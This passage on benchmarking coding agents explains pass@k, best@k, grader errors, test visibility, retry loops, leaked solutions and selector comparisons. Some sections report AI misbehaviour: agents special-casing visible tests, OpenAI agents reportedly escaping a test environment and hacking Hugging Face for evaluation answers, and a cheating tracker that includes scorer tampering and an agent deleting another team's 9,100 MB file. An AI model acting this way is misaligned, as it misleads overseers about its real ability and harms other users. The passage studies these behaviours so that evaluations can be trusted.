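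Cognition found that the code a project merged often wasn't good enough to serve as the reference. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the merged one, and in one case an agent checking the tasks found a security hole in the merged code. This is a reason to be cautious about audits like UTBoost, which compare every patch with the human fix.

### Regrading the stored candidates

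An evaluator who has kept every candidate can correct the grader without running the system again:

1. Sample some of the passes and some of the failures, spread over many tasks.
2. Have people who know the code judge each candidate without seeing the tests' verdict or the name of the system. Mix in some reference solutions, as METR did, to see how often the reviewers reject good code.
3. For each wrong program that passed, write a test that catches it. For each correct program that failed, loosen the test that rejected it.
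4. Run the new tests on the reference and on at least one correct solution written differently, and drop any test that only the reference can pass.
5. Regrade all stored candidates from every system, including the ones nobody reviewed.
6. Recalculate pass@1, pass@k and best@k, and report each under both the old and the new grader.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks with ten candidates each, and the tests accept 300 of the 1,000 candidates. Reviewers check 60 of the passes and find 6 wrong, then check 50 of the failures and find 2 correct. At those rates, about 30 wrong programs passed and 28 correct ones failed. The corrected pass@1 is 29.8%, close to the reported 30%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. But the tests accept about 4% of wrong programs and reject about 9% of correct ones, and these errors may not cancel at k = 10 or k = 100.

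False accepts and false rejects can cancel out in pass@k and still distort best@k. In the four-task grid, suppose a review shows that the tests wrongly accepted candidate B in task 3, the only candidate they accepted for that task, and wrongly rejected candidate A in task 4. Correcting both errors leaves pass@1 at 37.5% and pass@4 at 75%. But the selector had picked candidate A in task 4, so best@4 rises from 50% to 75% and the recovered share from 33% to 100%.

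If there is time to review only a few candidates, the most useful to review are those that are the only pass in their pool, because pass@k depends heavily on them. On the 5% task above, 36% of the passes are false, compared with only 2% on a task that the system solves 60% of the time, using the same tests. These reviews shouldn't go into the estimate of the overall error rates, since they target candidates where errors are common.

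Reviewing only passes or only failures biases the correction. UTBoost started from passes, so it could only lower scores. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that o3 often failed, so removing the flawed ones would raise nearly every score. A model that solved 400 of the 500 tasks, none of them among the 82 flawed ones, would rise from 80% to 95.7% after their removal, even though nobody had checked whether its 400 passes were correct.

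*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with the audit's results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. For pass@k, the trail should also include the stored candidates and their verdicts from both the original grader and the stricter one, so that readers can recalculate the score under the stricter one for any k.

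## Establishing which tests the system could see

A grader that makes no errors can still produce a misleading score if the system could use its tests while working. A system with a 20% chance of solving any task on each try will score about 89% if it may try ten times and stop as soon as the hidden tests pass. Every program counted as a pass will be correct, but a customer who runs the system once, without the hidden tests, will get a correct program 20% of the time.

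To interpret a score, readers need to know which tests the system could run before it submitted. These could be any of four kinds: examples in the task text, tests already in the project, tests the system wrote itself, and the hidden tests that grade it.

### Tests that a user would also have

HumanEval gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a short description. One prompt that Chen and colleagues print is for a function that sums the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and it includes three worked examples. Another is for a function that decodes a cipher, and it includes the encoder's code but no examples. Codex received the examples as text and never ran them. It wrote each program in one pass.

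A newer system can run the examples and rewrite any program that fails them. Its score is still a pass@1, because anyone who asks for the function has the same examples. But the score isn't comparable with Codex's. On tasks like the cipher, the system has no examples to run.

Datasets built from programming contests, such as CodeContests and LiveCodeBench, label tests as public or private. Public tests are mostly the examples printed in the problem statement, and private tests are held back for grading. AlphaCode's filter used only the public examples, whereas some experiments described earlier drew their "visible" tests from the grading suite.

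SWE-bench grades patches with two groups of tests, taken from the project and the change that fixed the bug. As OpenAI explains, the fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the real fix, so they check whether the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that a patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets the bug report and the code but isn't shown either group. But many of the pass-to-pass tests are in the project's own test files, where the agent can run them, because they check behavior that already worked.

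The project's existing tests and the hidden ones can disagree about a patch. According to Brand and Denain, SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original fix touched, and other researchers found patches that passed those files and broke tests elsewhere. A selector that runs the full suite would reject such patches even though the grader accepts them. The selector can also reject correct patches. Some fixes deliberately change how a function behaves and update the old tests to match, but the selector has only the old versions, which a correct patch fails.

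Tests that the system writes are part of its own work. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a script to reproduce the reported bug, edited the source code, and reran the script to check the fix. It submitted after 12 steps, and the hidden tests passed. Other runs took more than 100 turns. Each run still counts as one candidate, so the score is a pass@1.

The instructions can still affect a model's pass@1. Anthropic reported 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a prompt that told the model to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests before attempting the problem.

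### One task, four kinds of test

Suppose a project's median function gives wrong answers for lists of even length. The bug report gives one example, saying that the median of 1, 3, 5, 7 should be 4. The project's existing tests cover only lists of odd length, some of them unsorted. The system writes one test, which checks that the median of 10, 2, 4, 8 is 6. The hidden tests include lists whose median isn't a whole number. The system generates ten candidates.

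| Candidates | What they do | Example | Existing tests | Own test | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fix the bug | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | Average the middle pair, but round down | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 1 | Return 4 for the list 1, 3, 5, 7 and change nothing else | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 2 | Average the middle pair, but no longer sort the list | pass | fail | fail | fail |
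| 3 | Edit the wrong function | fail | pass | fail | fail |

The selector picks at random among the candidates that pass the tests it can run.

| Tests available to the selector | Candidates left | Chance of a correct pick |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20% |
| Example | 7 | 29% |
| Existing tests | 8 | 25% |
| Example and existing tests | 5 | 40% |
| Own test | 4 | 50% |
| Hidden tests | 2 | 100% |

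Every row uses the same candidates. The 20% is pass@1 for this pool. The next four rows show best@10 with four different selectors. In the last row, the grader also chooses the candidate, so best@10 equals pass@10.

The system's own test helps most here, but it could also do the most harm. If the system wrote a test with 1 as the expected median of 1 and 2, the test would reject both correct candidates and accept the two that round down, so best@10 would be zero.

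### Retry loops

Many systems write a program, run tests and try again after a failure. Their scores depend on which tests they use to decide when to stop.

In Reflexion, a well-known method from 2023, the model writes its own tests for a task and then a program. If the program fails those tests, the model writes a note about what probably went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. The hidden tests run once, on the final program. Reflexion reported 91% pass@1 on HumanEval with GPT-4, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. The pass@1 label is correct because the whole loop produces one candidate without help from the grader, but it doesn't reflect the extra compute. On MBPP, where the self-written tests accepted more wrong programs, Reflexion scored slightly below plain GPT-4.

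A loop that retries until the hidden tests pass, with a limit of five independent tries, measures pass@5. If each try has a 20% chance of success, pass@5 is 67.2%, so reporting it as the result of a single try more than triples the system's apparent success rate.

Showing the system the hidden tests' error messages inflates the score further. In the median task, the system could see that its function returned 1 where the test expected 1.5 and work out that it should stop rounding down. Its next try is then much more likely to succeed than a fresh one, so the loop can score higher than pass@5.

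| What the system did | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| One run, using any tests except the hidden ones | Pass@1 |
| A loop guided by visible or self-written tests, with one final program | Pass@1 of the whole loop |
| k runs, with one chosen without the hidden tests | Best@k |
| k runs, with one chosen by the hidden tests | Pass@k |
| Up to k independent tries, stopping when the hidden tests pass | Pass@k |
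| The same, with the hidden tests' error messages shown between tries | None of these, and often higher than pass@k |

An evaluator can create such a loop by accident. Agent runs crash or time out, so the evaluator may rerun failed tasks in case the environment was broken. Rerunning every failed task once and keeping any success turns the score into pass@2. The decision to rerun should therefore depend only on evidence of a crash, even if the run had already written a correct patch.

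### What the SWE-bench leaderboard allows

The SWE-bench leaderboard has conditions meant to keep its scores close to pass@1. In 2025, its submission checklist asked teams to confirm four things:

- The system attempts each task only once.
- It doesn't use the lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.
- It doesn't use the dataset's "hints", which are comments that people posted on the bug report before work on the fix began.
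- It can't browse the web, or the team has taken steps to stop it from looking up the solutions.

The second condition matters even though the agent can run many of the pass-to-pass tests. The list shows which existing tests a correct patch must keep passing, and a test missing from it may be one the fix is supposed to change. The names of the fail-to-pass tests could reveal which function to repair.

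"Once" in the first condition means one submitted patch. Trae, a coding tool from ByteDance, announced first place on SWE-bench Verified with a system that drafted patches using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. A separate agent found existing tests in the project relevant to the bug report and used them to filter out bad patches. Trae says it followed the submission rules and used no knowledge of the hidden tests. Its score is a legitimate best@k, but a reader who takes the leaderboard's single-attempt rule literally would mistake it for the success rate of one run.

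### "High compute" scores

AI companies publish similar scores for their own models. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, published in February 2025, presented its new model as state of the art on SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain give Anthropic's scores as 62.3% for the model with simple tools and 70.2% with what they call custom scaffolding. Most of this scaffolding was a selection process that generated many patches per task, filtered them using visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose the winner.

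Anthropic described the same procedure more fully for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025:

1. Sample several attempts at each task in parallel.
2. Discard the patches that break the project's visible regression tests.
3. Let an internal scoring model choose the best of the remaining patches.

Selecting from "multiple parallel attempts" raised Anthropic's score from 77.2% to 82.0%. The 77.2% is a pass@1, averaged over ten trials on all 500 tasks. Anthropic states that it used no hidden test information, so the 82.0% is a best@k. It does not give the number of attempts, so k is unknown.

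Those ten trials would also be enough to calculate pass@k for any k up to 10. With pass@k and the number of parallel attempts, a reader could work out how much of the possible gain the scoring model recovered. Without both, the 4.8-point gain could come from an excellent selector with few attempts or a mediocre one with many.

Selection seems to have removed about a fifth of the failures in both cases. It removed 7.9 of 37.7 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.8 of 22.8 for Sonnet 4.5. The 7.9 is probably a little too high because Anthropic's reported score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 489 tasks, as Epoch AI notes. If the 62.3% counts the other 11 tasks as failures, the model solved 63.7% of the 489, and selection added 6.5 points.

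More recent systems use several agents, which makes scores harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and 91.9% in a multi-agent mode called Ultra, according to 赵 in *明天，GPT-5.6最强旗舰Sol将亮相！全新Ultra模式开启多智能体时代*. If the agents divide a task among themselves and assemble one solution, 91.9% is a pass@1 for the team. If each agent attempts the whole task and a selector picks the best result, it is a best@k. Either way, the score shows what a customer would get from Ultra, as long as the customer's version works the same way. The distinction matters when judging whether a better selector would raise the score.

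Other companies report pass@k directly. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* gives pass@1 and pass@3 for its coding agent and justifies pass@3 as achievable with a practical number of retries. That is true for users who can tell when a patch has failed. A developer who reruns the steps in the bug report will catch some bad patches, but not the ones that fix the reported case and break another. The developer's success rate with three tries therefore lies somewhere between pass@1 and pass@3.

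### Leaked solutions

An agent doesn't need the hidden tests if it can find the solution. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects that have already fixed the bugs. An evaluator who copies a project's repository and moves it back to the version before the fix may leave the later changes in its history, where `git log --all` will list them. An agent that installs the package's current release to check how it behaves may also end up with the repaired code on its disk. Programmers routinely read a project's history and install current releases, so an agent could find the fix without trying to cheat.

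NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination, which it defines as solving a task with information that the evaluators didn't intend the agent to have and that the agent wouldn't have in the situation the evaluation imitates. NIST searched old transcripts with an automated tool and had people check the cheating it flagged. It found cases on several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and warns that the tool may have missed others.

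Some SWE-bench bug reports suggest a fix, which one group of researchers called a "solution leak". Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often include suggested fixes and many projects ask for them. The second half of NIST's definition supports Brand and Denain's view, since a developer working on the bug would read the same suggestion. The suggestions do make those tasks easier, so a score that includes them is weaker evidence of how well a system fixes bugs that nobody has diagnosed.

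Like false passes, occasional leaks add up over several tries. Suppose an agent comes across the real fix on one run in ten, on tasks it can't otherwise solve. This adds 10 points to its pass@1 on those tasks and 41 points to its pass@5. Best@k rises too, because a copy of the real fix will pass almost any test a selector runs. Regrading with stricter tests won't catch the leaks, because the leaked patches are correct.

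A model may also have seen the solution in training, and no restriction on the agent's tools can prevent that. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand because more than ten public repositories already contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a contest site. Writing new problems protected the benchmark only until it was published. SWE-bench Verified never had that protection because it uses existing bug reports, half of them from 2020 or earlier and nearly half from one project, Django. Brand and Denain consider it safe to assume that current models have trained on the code and probably on the bug reports.

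In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) cites this as a prominent example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

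### Programs written to pass the visible tests

In the median task, one candidate returned 4 for the list in the bug report and otherwise left the bug unfixed. The hidden tests reject such a program, so it does little damage to pass@k, but it can do more damage to best@k. The selector filters the candidates with the visible tests, which are the example and the existing tests. This cuts the pool from ten candidates to five but keeps this one, doubling the share of candidates written specifically to pass those tests.

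If the visible tests are also used for grading, a program that fits those tests without solving the task counts as correct under both pass@k and best@k. The risk is greatest for teams that evaluate an agent on their own code, because the project's test suite is often the only one available.

The difference between a system's pass rates on visible and hidden tests gives a first indication of the problem. Of the ten median candidates, five pass the example and the existing tests, and two of those also pass the hidden tests. Of the three that fail the hidden tests, only one was special-cased. The other two have an ordinary bug, which is that they average the middle pair and round down. Someone has to read the code to tell special-casing from a bug.

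Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and reports the average share of cheating runs over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

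The last column of the table is calculated from Gray Swan's figures, on the assumption that a model is equally likely to cheat in every scenario.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 64.3% |
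| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 99.3% |

The last column is an upper limit, because the average chance over five runs is lower if a model cheats often in a few scenarios and never in the rest. A pool of five candidates is still much more likely to contain a cheating run than a single try is to be one, and a selector that relies on visible tests may pick that run. The figures cover every kind of cheating, so they don't show how often these models write code just to satisfy visible tests.

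### Questions to ask about a score

- How many complete runs did the system make for each task, and what chose among them?
- Which tests could the system or its selector run, and were any of them also in the grading suite?
- Did any information from the hidden tests reach the system before its final submission? This includes verdicts, error messages, test names and any decision to rerun a task because it had failed.
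- Could the agent reach the web, later versions of the code or newer releases of the package?
- Did the solutions become public before the developers collected the model's training data?
- Did anyone read a sample of the successful runs, looking for copied fixes and special-cased answers?
- Does the score cover every task? OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could be anything from 71.6% to 76.2% on the full set.

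Anthropic's notes on Claude Sonnet 4.5 cover much of this list in a few lines. They give the number of trials, the tools, the added prompt, the number of tasks and the selection steps, and they state that the selector had no hidden test information. They omit the number of parallel attempts and don't mention web access or the repository's history. Claude had a command shell, so it could have used either one unless the evaluator had blocked it.

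## Comparing systems that report different figures

Even if developers answer all of these questions about their own systems, their scores can be hard to compare. One may report pass@1, another pass@10, and a third best@10 with a selector that nobody else uses.

Suppose system A solves 50% of tasks on one try and 60% within ten, while system B solves 40% and 80%. A team that generates ten programs per task but can submit only one will score somewhere between the two figures for whichever system it uses, depending on how often its selector picks a correct program when there is one.

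| Recovered share | System A, best@10 | System B, best@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (random pick) | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| 25% | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| 33.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 75% | 57.5% | 70.0% |
| 100% (oracle) | 60.0% | 80.0% |

System A leads system B by 10 points on pass@1, but a perfect selector would add 10 points to A and 40 to B. B therefore catches up once a selector recovers a third of each system's gap between pass@1 and pass@10. Pass@1 ranks the two correctly for a team with no useful selector, and pass@10 does so for a team with a perfect one. The selectors that Galanti and colleagues tested recovered between 15% and 84% of the gap, depending on the benchmark and the tests, so neither figure is enough to decide which system a given team should use.

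The selector may also work better on one system's candidates than on the other's. B scores higher if its recovered share is more than 25% plus a quarter of A's share. If B's share is below 25%, A always scores higher, and if B's share is above 50%, B always does.

The same calculation applies to the CWE-bench results in the first section. GPT-6 Astra led DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 6.6 points on pass@1 and trailed it by 0.8 points on pass@4. If the selector recovered the same share of the gap between pass@1 and pass@4 for both models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would come out ahead only if that share exceeded 89%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on both measures, so it would stay first with any selector that recovered the same share for all three systems.

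### Setting up the comparison

1. Use the same tasks and the same version of the grader for every system.
2. Decide which tests the agents and selectors may run, and keep the grading tests away from both.
3. Set k, and set a budget per task that covers both generating and checking.
4. Run each generator at least k times on every task. Store every candidate with the full record of its run, and grade them all.
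5. Run every selector on every generator's pool, without showing it the grader's verdicts.
6. Calculate pass@1, best@k and pass@k for each combination from those same pools.
7. Compare the results task by task, since easy and hard tasks then affect both sides equally.

Comparisons need to account for the scaffold as much as the model. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists two single-run scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0: 62.9% with the Terminus-2 scaffold and 74.7% with Terminus-Kira. An April post about the same project (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.8% with a third scaffold, ForgeCode. The 19-point range for this one model is larger than most gains from selection. The SWE-bench leaderboard has one setting in which models run with the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and its maintainers record changes to the setup with a version number.

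Step 5 might produce the following results for systems A and B. One selector uses the project's existing tests, and the other is a scorer that A's developers trained on A's earlier runs.

| Selector | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 50% | 40% |
| Existing tests | 54% | 58% |
| Scorer trained on A's runs | 58% | 48% |
| Oracle | 60% | 80% |

If each team published only its best result, both would report 58% and the systems would look equal. The full table shows that the scorer adds 8 points to either system, out of a possible 10 on A and 40 on B. A better selector could raise the 58% results by at most 2 points for A and 22 for B. A buyer who has to take each system as sold needs only the two 58% figures, but a team that can combine a generator with any selector needs the whole table.

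### One pool, three selectors

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model called Scout to find the first mistake in a long agent run. It learned from runs in which human annotators had checked which steps were wrong. To use Scout as a selector, the researchers submit the run that it gives the highest probability of being correct. They compared it with two much larger models in the same role.

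| Model | Role | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | Selector | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Selector | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Selector | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent, one run | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Agent, one run | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Agent, one run | 67.4% | 76.8% |

The three selectors chose from identical candidates, so their scores are comparable. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, its lead over Gemini 3.0 Flash is three tasks out of 500. To judge a lead that small, a reader needs the number of tasks on which only one of the two selectors picked a correct run. If there were 25 such tasks, split 14 to 11, 25 fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 69% of the time.

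Scout's score and the agents' scores measure different things. Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier, didn't solve any of these tasks. It chose among runs that larger models had produced, which is how it reached what Rahman and colleagues describe as a higher success rate than far larger agents reach on their own. Kwok and colleagues had collected the runs, and the Terminal-Bench portion has five runs per task by Claude Opus 4.6. It is fairer to say that Scout raised Opus 4.6 from 81.8% to 90.2%, using five runs per task and some checking. Comparing the 90.2% with GPT-5.4's 81.8% compares five attempts with one, and these figures don't show what Scout would have scored by choosing among five GPT-5.4 runs.

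The SWE-bench Verified part of the pool mixes runs from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about three per task in total. The models' single-run scores are 75.6%, 76.8% and 75.8%, so a random pick would solve about 76.1% of tasks. Scout solves 78.0%, a gain of about 1.9 points over a random pick. Rahman and colleagues get a gain of 2.4 points because they start from Opus 4.6's score. Each of the Gemini selectors scored slightly below a random pick on one of the two benchmarks. Someone deciding whether to use selection at all should compare Scout's 78.0% with the 76.8% that Opus 4.5, the pool's best model, scores in one run without a selector.

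Rahman and colleagues list no pass@k for these pools, so the recovered share is unknown. Kwok and colleagues report one for a similar SWE-bench pool that uses MiniMax M2.5 instead of Opus 4.6. That pool's pass@1 was 76.1% and its pass@3 was 84.4%. Their selector reached 78.2%, a recovered share of 25%. If the pass@k of Scout's pool is about the same, Scout recovered a similar share.

Because both groups used the same Terminal-Bench runs, their selectors can also be compared directly. Kwok and colleagues' selector reached 86.4%, between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scout. Scout may have had an advantage, because its training data includes labeled runs from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench. If any of those runs attempted the same tasks, Scout may have learned which mistakes are common on them. Holding out whole tasks from training, rather than individual runs, would rule this out. BixBench, a set of biology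 data-analysis tasks, provides cleaner evidence because Scout's training data included nothing from that field. Using Scout to select among 16 runs there raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%.

In another comparison by Kwok and colleagues, selecting among five runs of GPT-5.3-Codex with the Terminus-2 scaffold gave 71.2%, compared with 62.9% for single runs of Claude Opus 4.6 and 68.5% for single runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro. They don't list GPT-5.3-Codex's single-run score alongside these, so the 2.7-point lead over Gemini could come from the selector, the generator or both.

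### Selecting at every step

*Agent-Editing World Model* uses the name Best@3 for two procedures that can give quite different scores. In the run-level procedure, a judge chooses among three finished runs, while in the step-level procedure it chooses among three proposed actions at each turn. The table shows both scores for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

| Benchmark | One ordinary run | Step-level Best@3 | Run-level Best@3 |
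|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Repo | 31.0% | 42.1% | 32.5% |
| NL2Repo | 15.5% | 17.3% | 16.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 26.6% | 31.5% | 32.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 34.2% | 35.8% | 38.3% |
| Average, with two web-search benchmarks | 34.5% | 38.9% | 38.9% |

The averages are identical, but step-level selection trails by 2.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro and leads by almost ten on Doc2Repo, where the agent builds a whole repository from its documentation. It may lead on Doc2Repo because three attempts at a whole repository are all likely to be incomplete, so choosing among them helps little, while a judge that steps in early can keep a single attempt on course. The advantage disappeared with the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the agent, where both versions scored 43.7% on Doc2Repo.

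The recovered share is meaningless for step-level selection, because a guided run can solve a task that all three unguided runs would have failed. Kwok and colleagues use a clearer label for the same kind of procedure, reporting that an agent's "pass@1" on Terminal-Bench rose from 49.8% to 54.3% as the number of proposed actions per step rose from one to nine. The label is correct, but readers need to know that the agent generated up to nine actions at each step to reach 54.3%.

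Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, tested both kinds of selection on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and measured the cost of each. Their method uses a 4-billion-parameter model to score each action the agent proposes. If the score falls below a threshold, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks one. Costs in the table are multiples of one ordinary run.

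| Procedure | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Agent's own model picks among three finished runs | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Agent's own model picks at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Small model picks at selected steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
| Pass@3 of the finished runs | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |

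The small model triggered the generation of alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps, and this matched or beat run-level selection at about a third of the cost. Picking at every step shortened runs from 46 steps to 39 for MiniMax-M2.7 but made them more expensive, because the agent generated three actions at each step and then reread them all to judge them. A comparison based on step counts would therefore have made this method look efficient, although it was the most wasteful.

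Two details favor the small model. Zou and colleagues count its computation as free because it runs locally. They also chose its threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 using 202 of the 500 test tasks, which could inflate the 77.2%. They didn't tune the threshold again for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the 1.7-point gain there is better evidence. Both gains are small enough that run-to-run noise could explain much of them.

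### Matching the budgets

Best@k costs k runs plus the checking, so a fair comparison is with whatever else the same money would buy. Suppose a run costs $2.00 with system A and $0.25 with system B, and checking costs $0.10 per candidate. Ten runs with selection then cost $21.00 on A and $3.50 on B. With $3.50 per task, a team can afford one run of A, which solves 50% of tasks, or ten runs of B with selection. B comes out ahead in that comparison once its selector recovers a quarter of the gap, compared with a third when both systems get ten runs.

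Now add a stronger model that solves 65% of the tasks on one try for $3.00. To beat it, ten runs of B need a recovered share of more than

(stronger model's pass@1 − B's pass@1) / (B's pass@10 − B's pass@1)

which is (65 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 62.5%. If the result is above 100%, no selector can close the gap and the only remedy is more runs. With a recovered share of 75%, B solves 70%, and each extra solved task costs $10, because 100 tasks cost $50 more and B solves five more of them.

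Kim and colleagues tested agents on rewriting missing functions in published research code, and their results fit this formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 31.8% on one try and 42.2% within five, while GPT-4o scored 35.3% and 48.2%. Five Claude runs would beat a single GPT-4o run with any selector that recovered more than 34% of the gap between Claude's two scores. A headline based on that comparison would be accurate but misleading, because GPT-4o keeps its lead when both models get five runs and equally good selection.

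Selectors should also be compared at equal budgets. Kwok and colleagues varied how many pairs of runs the judge compared on a pool of 20 runs per Terminal-Bench task, where a random pick solves 52.6% of tasks. An older method called V1 reached 64.6% with 1,400 comparisons across the benchmark, 12 points above a random pick. Comparing every pair took 13,111 comparisons, more than nine times as many, and reached 67.4%, which added less than 3 points. At similar budgets of 4,200 and 4,723 comparisons, V1 scored 65.6% and the new method 66.2%, a difference of about half a task out of 89. Comparing V1 at its smallest budget with the new method at its largest would have shown a gap of 2.8 points instead of 0.6.

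If users will be waiting for the result, a report should give the waiting time as well as the monetary cost. Ten runs in parallel take about as long as the slowest one, while ten in sequence may take all day.

### What to report

The table lists what readers need for a comparison, filled in for system B with invented details.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Generator | Model B with scaffold version 2.1, temperature 0.8, no web access |
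| Tasks and grader | All 500 tasks of benchmark version 4, graded by its hidden tests |
| Tests available before submission | The projects' existing tests, for both agent and selector |
| Kind of selection | One of 10 finished, independent runs |
| Selector | Drops runs that break existing tests, then submits the one that a trained scorer rates highest; never declines |
| Selector's training data | 3,000 graded runs on projects outside the benchmark |
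| Pass@1 | 40.0%, standard error 1.4 points |
| Best@10 | 70.0%, standard error 2.0 points |
| Pass@10 | 80.0%, standard error 1.8 points |
| Same selector on system A's runs | Pass@1 50.0%, best@10 57.5%, pass@10 60.0% |
| Cost per task | $2.50 to generate and $1.00 to check |
| Stored data | All 5,000 candidates for B, with the selector's scores and the grader's verdicts |

A team whose own selector recovers only a quarter of the gap can calculate from these entries that B would give it about 50%, not 70%. It could check that estimate on the stored candidates before doing any new runs.
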